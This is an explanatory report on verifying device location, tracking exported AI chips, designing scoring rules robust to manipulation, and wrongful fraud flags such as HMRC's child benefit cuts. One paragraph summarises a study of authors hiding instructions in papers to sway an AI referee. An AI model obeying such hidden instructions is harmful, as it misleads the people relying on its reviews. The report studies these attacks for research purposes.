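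An accomplice can stand near the verifier while the driver stays at home. If the accomplice only forwards the questions and answers, the round trip includes the journey to the driver's phone and back, so the replies arrive too late to pass the check. But if the driver's phone has already given the accomplice its secret bits, the accomplice can reply on time and the driver's phone can sign afterwards, even though the check has measured only the accomplice's distance. The protocol therefore needs hardware that keeps the bits secret even from the phone's owner, and attestation can show that the device has such hardware.

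Ordinary networks give much looser bounds because cables bend and equipment along the way holds messages in queues. A mobile connection can easily take 30 milliseconds for a round trip, which proves only that the phone is within 4,500 kilometres of the verifier. The verifier could reduce this to 3,000 kilometres by assuming that the messages travelled through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower. But that bound is inferred rather than proved, because someone could be using a faster radio link.

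### Asking the operator or a witness

A mobile operator knows roughly where its customers' phones are, because each phone connects through a particular mast. A bank can ask the operator whether a customer's phone is in the area the customer claims. Someone who has altered their phone can't edit the operator's records, so the operator's answer is much more useful than coordinates from an app on that phone.

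A mobile operator's location check proves that a device using the customer's SIM was connected to a certain mast, provided the operator's records are right. In a city this may narrow the location to a few streets, but a rural mast can cover many kilometres. The network also measures each phone's apparent distance from the mast and adjusts its timing so that transmissions from different phones arrive in their proper time slots. In 4G, one step of this adjustment corresponds to about 78 metres. This isn't distance bounding, because the slots are scheduled in advance and a tampered radio could transmit early to appear closer.

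The bank has to trust the operator's staff, its computers and the way it assigns numbers to SIM cards. Sometimes a thief persuades an operator to move a victim's number to a SIM in the thief's phone. If the bank asks where the customer's phone is, the operator will then report the location of the thief's phone. When the customer travels abroad, the answer may also depend on a foreign operator.

Nearby devices can act as witnesses by signing statements that they detected the driver's phone over a short-range radio link. The signature proves only that somebody with the witness's key made the statement, so the statement's value depends on whether the witness is honest and independent of the driver. The witness also needs distance bounding, or a relay could make the driver's phone seem near when it isn't.

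How the platform picks the witnesses matters as much as how many it asks. Suppose 100 phones are near the airport and five belong to accomplices. If the platform picks three at random, the chance that all three are accomplices is about one in 16,000, but a cheating driver allowed to choose the witnesses would simply pick three accomplices. Random selection is also much weaker on a quiet road with three honest phones and 12 Sybil devices, where it picks three Sybil devices 48% of the time.

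Honest witnesses can also be wrong, because a false satellite broadcast can shift their positions and the driver's by the same amount. Argo and colleagues describe an experiment on phones that share raw satellite measurements to improve one another's accuracy. During an attack, some phones still reported their true position but had picked up some of the false signals, so the measurements they shared could have caused errors in other phones' positions. A platform can install its own beacons at an airport taxi rank instead of relying on strangers, but it can't do that on every street.

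### Tracking exported AI chips

Delay-based proof suits AI chips much better than phones. Chips in a data centre stay in one place on a fast wired connection, and regulators mainly want to know which country they are in. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls such diversion indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown.

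The main proposal uses *landmark servers*, trusted computers at known locations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server sends it a message, or "ping", and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. If the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres. A reply from the nearest part of China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak inside most data centres, and the chip's owner could spoof them.

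*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes combining the delays from several landmarks to narrow the area further. It notes that locating chips close to a restricted country's border may require unusually high accuracy. If the border is 100 kilometres from the server, only a reply within 0.67 milliseconds proves that the chip hasn't crossed it, and replies may rarely arrive that quickly on a busy network.

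In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, judged that software-only location verification was feasible and relatively cheap. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. A demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how often the method would fail across the many thousands that companies export.

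Pings could expose replicas that deceive inspectors, because a replica can't sign a reply with the missing chip's key. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly put non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial numbers, in place of servers they had already shipped. One of them reportedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

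The missing chips would probably not respond from China either, because their new owner can keep them offline. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored, and honest owners also switch machines off. A chip's failure to respond is therefore as ambiguous as silence from a truck's tracker.

Even so, a list of silent chips could be an improvement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, holds records that mostly show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are still there. CSET recommends using pings to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up. It also wants an independent, certified organisation to run the landmark servers, since whoever runs them could falsify the results. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check that works on silent chips. Regulators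 would ask owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

Transformer reports that Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data. The company also has software called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring them. Such software could help an honest owner find missing equipment. To be useful against a dishonest owner, it would need a key that the owner can't extract, and there would have to be consequences for not installing it.

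The industry's public and reported private statements differ on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who cosponsors the bill that would require tracking, said Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

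That bill is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The version in June amendment papers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the government a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the committee's March version accepts periodic on-site audits as an alternative to pings and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

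By 9 December 2026, negotiators had included the act in the annual defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, replies that the bill requires nothing that would disable a chip or restrict where it works. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would still create new security weaknesses and burden trusted companies while doing little to stop Chinese developers. He prefers better checks on customers and resellers. CSET is more supportive of a system of pings and inspections, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received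 too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, which is a more modest aim than proving where every chip is.

### Who is using the device?

A chip in Malaysia can answer every ping while training a model for a customer in China who rents it over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat who uses a chip, and for what, as questions separate from where it is, which call for checks on customers and audits of cloud companies. When they wrote, American export rules did not yet cover such remote access.

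For lorries and phones also, proving where a device was does not prove who was with it. An OSNMA tachograph can help establish where a lorry went, but a driver who has used up his legal hours may insert a colleague's card and keep driving. If a loan applicant leaves a spare phone at a friend's flat, as in the earlier example, authenticated satellite signals, attested software, a prompt reply and an honest operator can all correctly confirm that the phone was there overnight.

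## Can a decision rule be made robust to people who know it?

A lender that can't detect a manipulation can sometimes make it unprofitable, as long as it knows roughly what the manipulation costs people. For example, an applicant might leave a spare phone at a friend's flat to appear to live at a good address. The lender may have no way to tell, but it decides how many points a good address is worth, and if it is worth very few, she may not bother.

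Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*, the title of a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. They model it as a game in which the designer first commits to a scoring rule, and people then change their signals if a better decision is worth the effort or expense. The designer expects this and picks the rule that works best after people have responded.

According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), Hardt and colleagues showed that no known algorithm can quickly find a near-optimal classifier in every case, but they also gave a fast method for certain kinds of manipulation cost. Björkegren and colleagues chose a simple kind of cost, measured it on real phone users in Kenya, and tested the resulting rules on them.

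### How far will people shift a signal?

Suppose a lender scores applicants on one signal, x, such as the number of calls they make in a week. The score is α + βx, where β is the weight on the signal and α is a constant. An applicant's natural behaviour is x₀. She can move away from it, but each step is harder than the last, since the first extra call to a cousin is no trouble and the fiftieth is a chore. If the cost rises with the square of the change, her benefit from the score minus her cost is

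α + βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

where c is her manipulation cost. She stops when one more call would cost as much as it adds to her score, which happens when β = c(x − x₀). Her new behaviour is therefore

x = x₀ + β/c

With several signals, this becomes x = x₀ + C⁻¹β, where β is the list of weights and C is a matrix that records how hard each signal is to change and whether changing one makes another easier to change.

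If the weight β is 2, an applicant with a manipulation cost c of 1 shifts her signal by 2, and one with a cost of 10 shifts it by 0.2, so their scores rise by 4 and 0.4. In general the score rises by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the gain from manipulation, and halving it cuts the gain by three quarters.

If everyone had a cost of 1, every score would rise by 4, and the lender could restore the original scores by lowering the constant α by 4. This correction fails when costs differ. Suppose the applicant with a cost of 1 naturally makes 5 calls and the one with a cost of 10 makes 6. Their honest scores are 10 and 12, but after both respond they are 14 and 12.4. The lender now ranks them in the wrong order, and lowering α can't fix this because it lowers both scores equally.

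Even when costs are equal, people waste effort. In this example, everyone with a cost of 1 spends 2 on extra calls just to stay level with everyone else. A lender that cares only about its own accuracy has no reason to mind this waste, but a government deciding who gets aid probably should.

A loan is often all or nothing, which changes who has a reason to manipulate. Suppose people deserve a loan if their natural signal is at least 50, the loan is worth 2 to each of them, and shifting the signal by d costs ½cd², where c varies between applicants. An applicant with c = 1 will shift her signal by up to 2 to get the loan, and one with c = 10 by only about 0.63. If c were 1 for everyone, the lender could raise the cut-off to 52 and approve exactly the right people, although those with natural signals between 50 and 52 would have to manipulate to get a loan they deserved. With both kinds of applicant,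 no single cut-off works. A cut-off of 52 turns away some deserving applicants with c = 10, and a cut-off of 50 approves some undeserving ones with c = 1.

### Putting the response into the calculation

Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the average squared error on old records. Björkegren and colleagues minimise the error on the behaviour they expect after people learn the rule:

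average of [y − α − β(x₀ + C⁻¹β)]²

where y is the right decision for each person. They call the result a *strategy-robust* rule.

A case with one signal shows what this does. Suppose the right score for each applicant equals her natural signal, which has a variance of 1. Half the applicants have a cost of 1 and half a cost of 10, whatever their natural signal. Ordinary regression sets the weight to 1, which is perfect until people respond. Then half the scores rise by 1 and half by 0.1. Subtracting the average rise leaves every score wrong by 0.45, for a squared error of 0.2025. With a different weight, the squared error is

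(1 − β)² + 0.2025β⁴

The first term is the error from giving a good signal too little weight, and the second is the effect of the remaining manipulation. Their sum is lowest, at 0.12, when the weight is about 0.80. The robust rule fits the old records worse than ordinary regression does, but after people respond, its error is about 40% lower.

With several signals, the method also moves weight towards those that are harder to change. Standard methods can do the opposite. *LASSO*, a common form of regression, penalises large weights and drops the signals that seem least useful. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the more informative of two signals was also eight times easier to change. LASSO dropped the other signal first, leaving the lender to rely on the one that was easier to manipulate.

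Someone designing a rule by hand might leave out every signal that people can easily change. This reduces manipulation but also discards information. In the Kenyan data, a phone's average battery level was easy to change but was also among the best predictors. A rule can still benefit from giving such a signal a small weight.

### What does it cost to change a phone habit?

Björkegren and colleagues modelled their experiment on Kenya's phone-based lenders. Regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. They built the app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and it recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level, Wi-Fi connections and location. One version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reports 1,557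 participants.

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment and used their phones as usual, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the habit and the amount at random, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the rewards. If a reward of 1 cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts, the formula x = x₀ + β/c gives a cost c of 1/29, or about 0.035.

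| Habit | Estimated cost c | Change for a reward of 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | Less than 1 more |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

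Incoming calls cost more than twice as much to change as outgoing calls, perhaps because receiving a call depends on someone else. Changing one behaviour sometimes changed another. Participants who were paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. The researchers could not measure most of these effects precisely, so they set those to zero in the model.

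The very large cost estimates mean only that the researchers detected almost no response. The highest estimate in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) was 184 billion, for the share of time a participant spent within 500 metres of the study office. That estimate describes people who have to travel, and few people would move their daily lives across Nairobi for a few dollars. But a participant with one of the doctored phones that American drivers bought could have appeared to be at the office all week without leaving home. A lender would be seriously mistaken to treat the estimate as proof that location is hard to manipulate.

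Changing behaviour was also easier for some people than for others. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences were largest for the habits that were easiest to change. Texting is therefore a poor signal, because people change it a lot and some change it much more than others.

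### Does the robust rule survive disclosure?

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula behind the decision and a calculator with sliders that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them. The researchers limited each formula to three habits so that people could read it on a small screen.

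The standard rule for income, fitted with LASSO, added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. Dividing by the costs in the table gives a prediction that a typical participant who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text sent, which gives a predicted reduction of about 3. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change. People who saw a formula for income sent about 17 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

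To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each payment with what they would have paid if they had known the person's true characteristics. Across all the characteristics they tested, the standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64, or 23% higher, when participants could see it. The robust rule's typical error when public was $4.13, which is 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule.

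Both percentages use the secret standard rule as the baseline, so 9.3% is the increase in error from replacing a secret standard rule with a public robust one. The robust rule's own error was $3.71 when secret and rose 11% when the rule was disclosed, about half the increase for the standard rule.

The difference between the two public rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but its size is uncertain. Given the reported standard errors, the 23% could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and the 9.3% anywhere from 1% to 18%. For income alone, the experiment was too small to show which public rule was better.

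Two features of the design affect how far the result generalises. Björkegren and colleagues chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge in the appendix that this tends to favour rules sensitive to manipulation, so the average benefit elsewhere may be smaller. The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in income, probably because the participants were fairly similar and the app observed them only briefly.

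The model overestimated the typical error of the public standard rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method may work mainly by avoiding rules that are especially easy to manipulate, rather than by predicting exactly how much people will manipulate them. This is encouraging for a lender with only rough estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate.

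The robust rule also lost little accuracy when nobody was trying to manipulate it. On data from ordinary weeks, its error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's. The loss will be larger in cases where the designer has to give up more information for protection.

### Keeping the rule secret

Most lenders protect their rules by not publishing them, and in a study in Kenya this worked well over one week. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify a certain type of person, such as high earners, often guessed wrong about what to change. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule penalised, whereas 75% were in the direction it rewarded when participants could see the formula.

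But the participants had little chance to learn, whereas a real borrower can apply again next month and compare results with her neighbours. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Working out a lender's decision rule may not take much cleverness. If the lender reveals a numerical score and uses a linear rule with three signals, four well-chosen applications are enough to calculate the three weights and the constant. Yes-or-no decisions reveal less, but each one can still halve the range in which a cut-off may lie, so ten are enough to narrow 1,000 possible values down to one. A complicated classifier would take more applications to work out, but a fraudster only needs to find one kind of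 applicant that it reliably approves.

The lender can make probing slower and harder by limiting applications per person, delaying decisions, or showing broad categories instead of exact scores. Limits per person work only if new identities are hard to obtain, and Sybil devices are designed to get round such limits. Delays and vague answers also make the service worse for honest applicants, some of whom may have a legal right to an explanation.

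A secret rule can also fail without warning. The lender's figures look good until someone works out how to game the rule, and the method can then spread within days. With a public rule, the lender can at least measure how people respond before relying on the rule for large loans.

### Why retraining may not catch up

Engineers who keep a rule secret usually also retrain it as people's behaviour changes. This resembles adversarial training against forged trips, except that the new data come from real behaviour that people have altered. In their 2020 simulation, Björkegren and colleagues gave the designer three signals, and the most informative was also the easiest to change. Each retraining used all the data collected so far.

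| Rule | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3,961 |
| After one retraining | 626 |
| After two | 8.4 |
| After three | 4.4 |
| After 100 | 2.1 |
| Robust rule with correct costs | 1.9 |
| Robust rule with misjudged costs | 10.8 |
| The same, after one retraining | 4.4 |
| The same, after two | 2.5 |

Retraining eventually came close to matching the robust rule, but the early versions made very bad decisions, and in practice a lender would have used each of them on real applications. A lender also has to wait to see who repays before it can retrain, so with three-month loans, three retrainings take at least nine months.

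The last three rows suggest that a lender can avoid the worst failures by starting with rough cost estimates, then improve the rule by retraining. The designer overestimated the costs by a factor of two and ignored the links between signals, yet the first robust rule still did far better than ordinary regression. Retraining then corrected most of the remaining error.

The simulation also shows how much accuracy a robust rule can lose when nobody manipulates anything. In that case its squared error was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for ordinary regression. A lender whose customers don't know or care about the rule would be much better off with ordinary regression.

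A rule retrained on only the latest data can fail to settle. In the 2025 version of the simulation, the squared error went from 4,198 to 1,491, then to 4,215 and 1,488, and it was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9. The error swings because the first rule gives a large weight to the most informative signal, so people manipulate that signal until it is nearly useless. The retrained rule ignores it, people stop manipulating it, and the next batch of data makes it look highly informative again.

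The weights and costs mostly determine the size of these errors. The first rule gave the easily changed signal a weight of 3. Half the simulated people had a cost of 1 for this signal and half had a cost of 0.1, so their scores rose by 9 and 90. Subtracting the average rise of 49.5 from every score would still leave each one wrong by about 40.5, a squared error of about 1,640.

Even when repeated retraining settles on a stable rule, that rule can be worse than the robust one. In the earlier example with one signal, retraining leads to a weight of about 0.87 and an error of 0.13, while the robust rule has a weight of 0.80 and an error of 0.12. Each retraining takes the current amount of manipulation as fixed, although a lower weight would give people less reason to manipulate. The gap is small here, but it can be larger. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the manipulation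 costs they had measured in Kenya, the rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

### Random weights and random checks

Changing the weights at random makes them harder to predict but may not reduce manipulation. Suppose a lender tosses a coin each week to decide whether a signal has a weight of 0 or 4. The average weight is 2, so someone with a cost of 1 who cares only about her average gain will shift her signal by 2, as she would with a fixed weight of 2, while the lender's decisions become noisier.

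Björkegren and colleagues point out that random weights reduce manipulation by people who dislike risk. They may not want to spend a week making calls that might not count. But the researchers also object that randomising the rule defeats one of the main purposes of publishing it, which is to let people know how they will be judged. Organised fraudsters would probably be the least discouraged, because they can spread the risk over many accounts.

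Random checks are more promising, because people can know all about them without being able to avoid them. Suppose faking a location earns a driver an extra $4 a ride, and the platform thoroughly investigates 1% of rides, chosen at random. If a driver it catches loses an account worth L dollars, cheating pays on average only when

0.99 × 4 > 0.01 × L

or when the account is worth less than $396. A full-time driver with a good rating has more than that to lose. For a disposable account worth $10, the platform would have to check about 29% of rides, and twice as many if its investigation missed half the fakes. Random checks therefore work best alongside measures that make accounts hard to replace.

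The same checks that correct the training data would also show how common manipulation is among all rides, which a platform can't learn from flagged rides alone.

### When manipulation is informative

So far, the cost of manipulation has been unrelated to whether someone deserves a good decision. If manipulation is easier for deserving people, it can make the rule more accurate. Suppose reliable borrowers have a cost of 1 and unreliable ones a cost of 10. With a weight of 2, reliable borrowers' scores rise by 4 and unreliable borrowers' by 0.4, so the gap between the groups grows by 3.6. The economist Michael Spence described the same effect in job markets in 1973. A qualification can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as it is easier for them to get.

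Digital credit may be an example of this. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people listed the hope of a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. This is manipulation in the sense used here, because they are changing their behaviour to get a better decision. But people with a steady income can save more easily, so the lender may still learn something useful from the balance. The customer also ends up with savings.

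Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which people who found manipulation easier also tended to deserve larger payments. Even the ordinary rule became more accurate once people responded to it. The robust rule did better still because it raised the weight on the signals people were manipulating, so a lender that always cut the weight on such signals would have missed this gain.

With location fraud, the relationship is probably reversed. Someone who runs racks of phones can fake a signal more easily than an honest driver can change it, so a high score may come to indicate fraud. The lender or platform has to find out which direction holds, and it can do so only from cases where it eventually learns who was honest.

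Detecting manipulation can also help a decision-maker judge the work submitted. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (2025) models academic peer review in which authors can hide instructions in a paper to influence an AI referee. When the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with low-quality papers take the risk, so hidden instructions are a sign that the paper is low quality. Referees respond by reading some papers themselves and leaving others to the AI. In the model, this can make peer review work better than if manipulation were impossible, at least when the AI's own reviews are poor.

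Something similar could happen on a ride-hailing platform, where drivers with good records have more to lose from a ban. A platform could then treat a doctored phone as evidence about a driver's other rides. This evidence would be unreliable if honest drivers also used such phones, for example to see destinations before accepting a ride, as the phones in the American case allowed.

### When the measured costs stop applying

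Measuring costs properly takes a lot of work. The Kenyan experiment ran for about six months and paid hundreds of people a week to change their habits. Björkegren and colleagues also tried the cheaper method of asking 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how much Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations of public rules for income, using the guesses still cut the typical error from $3.88 to $3.64, and using the measured costs cut it only slightly further, to $3.59. The guesses didn't improve the rules for intelligence.

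The model's assumption that each extra unit of an activity is harder than the last does not always hold. One person surveyed said that if the reward for a second of talking were more than the price of the call, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The second hour would be no harder than the first. Software can also make manipulation much easier. If a free app sent texts automatically, the cost of 0.035 measured in 2019 would not apply to the app's users.

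Doctored phones fit the model even less well, because most of their cost comes at the start. A Chinese driver who would have recovered that cost in 34 rides needs 67 if the platform halves the bonus, so fewer drivers will buy the phone. But those who buy it have no reason to fake their location less. A small weight discourages people who change their conduct gradually, but it works against spoofing only if the total gain is too small to justify buying the tool.

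The same phone may also fake several signals at once. The robust rule moves weight from signals that are easy to fake to ones that are hard to fake, which achieves little if one program can alter them all. Attestation, comparisons with other people's records and random checks can restore some of the difference in difficulty by making particular signals harder to fake. The designer can then safely give those signals more weight, but has to measure again how hard each signal is to fake whenever a new tool appears.

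The model also assumes that making extra phone calls doesn't make people richer. But some behaviours do change the outcome they are used to predict. Driving more slowly, for example, reduces the risk of an accident, so an insurer may do best to give speed more weight than prediction alone would justify.

Organised fraud differs most from the experiment. The model assumes that people act alone and all value a given decision equally, but a borrower who plans to repay gains only the use of the money for a while, whereas a thief gains the whole loan. If a $5 loan is worth 50 cents to the honest borrower and $5 to the thief, and both face the same manipulation costs, the thief will shift a signal ten times as far. The Kenyan participants kept their rewards, so in this respect they were more like thieves than borrowers. But each had one account and could win at most about $10 a week, which is hardly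 enough to pay for 30 SIM cards and months of research.

A gang can also spread its costs over many accounts. If a program that imitates good borrowers costs $5,000 to develop, that is far too much to spend to get one small loan, but it is only $10 per account for 500 accounts. Lowering the weight on one signal does little against such a gang. A lender could limit its losses more reliably by starting every new account with a very small loan and capping the total it lends to new accounts each day.

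## Who is wrongly flagged, and what does checking cost in privacy?

Detectors flag honest people more often than readers would expect from their accuracy figures. Those people then bear part of the burden of fraud, as honest newcomers do when a lender starts every new customer on a very small loan.

### Two checks on a million trips

Suppose drivers forge 5,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 trips, and a detector catches 94% of the forged trips but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would raise 4,700 correct flags and 19,900 wrong ones (2% of 995,000), so only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

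The platform then runs a second check on the flagged trips. If this check catches 90% of forged trips and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, 4,230 forged trips and 398 honest ones stay flagged. 91% of the trips still flagged are forged, but the second check clears 470 forged trips that the first check had caught.

The 91% holds only if an honest trip that fails the first check is no more likely than any other honest trip to fail the second. Often it is more likely, because the same problem can cause both failures. Poor reception between tall buildings, for example, can make a car seem both to leave the road and to change speed impossibly. If 30% of the honest trips that fail the first check also fail the second, 5,970 wrong flags remain and only 41% of flags are right. A platform can measure this overlap by running both checks on trips it knows to be honest.

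Even with independent checks, an honest trip has a 0.04% chance of failing both, so a full-time driver who makes 2,000 trips a year has about a 55% chance of at least one double failure. This assumes that errors occur at random. In practice, they probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as those who have old phones or regularly drive through areas with poor reception.

### The missing return flight

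The British tax authority, HMRC, encountered dependent errors on a large scale in 2025. It pays child benefit to parents, and claims that continue after people move abroad are one of the most common sources of fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC realised in 2021 that the Home Office's international travel data could help find these claimants. It ran a pilot that matched airline data against claimants' records, as the law required, and then extended the scheme.

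HMRC stopped child benefit payments to about 23,800 families. About 13,700 of them were entitled to the money, 9,600 were not, and 500 cases remain unresolved, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. This means about 59% of the settled cases were mistakes. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts the number of mistakes above 17,000.

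Child benefit goes to 6.9 million people, according to Briefly's *HMRC cuts child benefit for 23,500 families based on incomplete travel data*, so 13,700 mistakes amount to about one recipient in 500, or 0.2%. Even at that low rate, the test produced more wrong flags than right ones, because so few recipients had emigrated.

HMRC's Child Benefit scheme looked for people who had left and not come back, but a single error in the travel data could make it appear that a family had done both. One family never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, yet the records contained their outward booking and no return. Other families flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, across an open land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother in Belfast who took a short trip to Italy and then received a letter saying her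 payments had stopped.

Payroll records would make a better second check, because they would still show British wages for an employee who booked a flight but didn't take it. They wouldn't help a parent without a job, who would need something like a school's attendance record.

Early figures made the scheme look much more accurate than it was. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* quotes a letter saying that 3,673 of 23,794 customers (15%) had been confirmed as eligible. But that count left out eligible families whose reviews weren't finished. Any agency that estimates its error rate from successful appeals has the same problem, and also misses wrongly flagged people who never appeal.

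The 9,600 ineligible families were a real problem for HMRC. GB News' *'We're very sorry'* reports that the scheme was first said to have prevented £17 million of improper payments over 12 months. HMRC could have used the travel data as a reason to write to families and ask where they lived. It did much more harm by stopping their payments first. The scheme is due to resume, despite continuing concern about the data.

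### Innocent reasons for a suspicious record

Most kinds of manipulation have an innocent double that leaves much the same trace.

| Innocent cause | What the detector may record | What could clear the person |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reception | Jumps, gaps, positions off the road | Other drivers' records from the same street |
| Somebody else's jammer or false broadcast | A lost signal or an impossible move | Nearby devices with the same fault at the same time |
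| An old phone | Sparse positions, failed attestation | The same faults on trips nobody disputes |
| A shared phone | Several accounts on one device | An identity check on each account holder |
| A disability | Unusual typing, long stops, slow deliveries | The person's explanation, if the reviewer may accept it |
| Unusual work | Night trips, odd places, irregular hours | A client's or employer's records |
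| A privacy tool | A relay's address, blurred or missing positions | A receipt or other record of the event itself |

Privacy tools are an awkward case because honest people use them to obscure their location or internet traffic, as fraudsters do. A customer may give an app only her approximate position, or use a relay so that advertisers can't follow her online. Uber lists "disabling your location" among the actions that can count as fraud at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. A platform can reasonably require a driver in a virtual queue to show that he is there. But if it also counts gaps in his location data from his time off against him, it penalises him for wanting privacy after work.

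Slow work can look like fraud too. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) describes "time-on-trip fraud", which includes a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than both GPS estimates and other deliveries in the same city. A courier with a bad knee, or one whose customers mostly live in tower blocks, could easily produce that pattern. Comparing him with couriers at the same addresses, rather than with the whole city, would remove some of the error.

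### What happens when a driver objects

Under the Colorado policy, Uber uses automated systems and fraud specialists to find fraud, including GPS manipulation. A driver who loses access has 30 days to appeal and can send dashcam video, audio or a police report. Uber normally answers within 14 days. The procedure is sensible as written, but how much it protects an honest driver depends on what the reviewer does with the evidence.

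In April 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to reinstate Umair Ayyub, a delivery driver in Canberra whose account the company had closed over low customer ratings. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that the process was entirely automatic up to the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then read his response, but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include traffic, parking or the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. The commission found that the applicable code required genuine human judgment.

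Human reviewers can also make these mistakes. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that Uber rejected one driver's new licence as fraudulent after the licence left out his middle initial, which wasn't on his birth certificate. Uber reinstated him and another driver, who had changed her name when she married, after the station sent it their documents. The company said that its systems may flag a driver first, but that a human had made the errors and that nobody loses an account without human review.

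In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (December 2025), the Fair Work Commission found that Amazon had unfairly deactivated a Flex driver after a customer complained that he had entered a house. Amazon gave him 48 hours to respond or ask for a discussion, but sent the final notice after about 21. He had replied within two hours and asked Amazon to call his wife or a friend because he found written English difficult, but nobody called. He had also answered 11 notices about supposed delivery faults, and Amazon had withdrawn six of them on appeal. That is a high share, although drivers are more likely to contest notices they think are wrong.

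These disputes show how an appeal can fail, but not how often location checks are wrong, because none of them depended on coordinates. A driver accused of faking GPS would find it harder to appeal than one who can show a valid licence, because he would have to prove where he was on a particular afternoon, perhaps weeks earlier.

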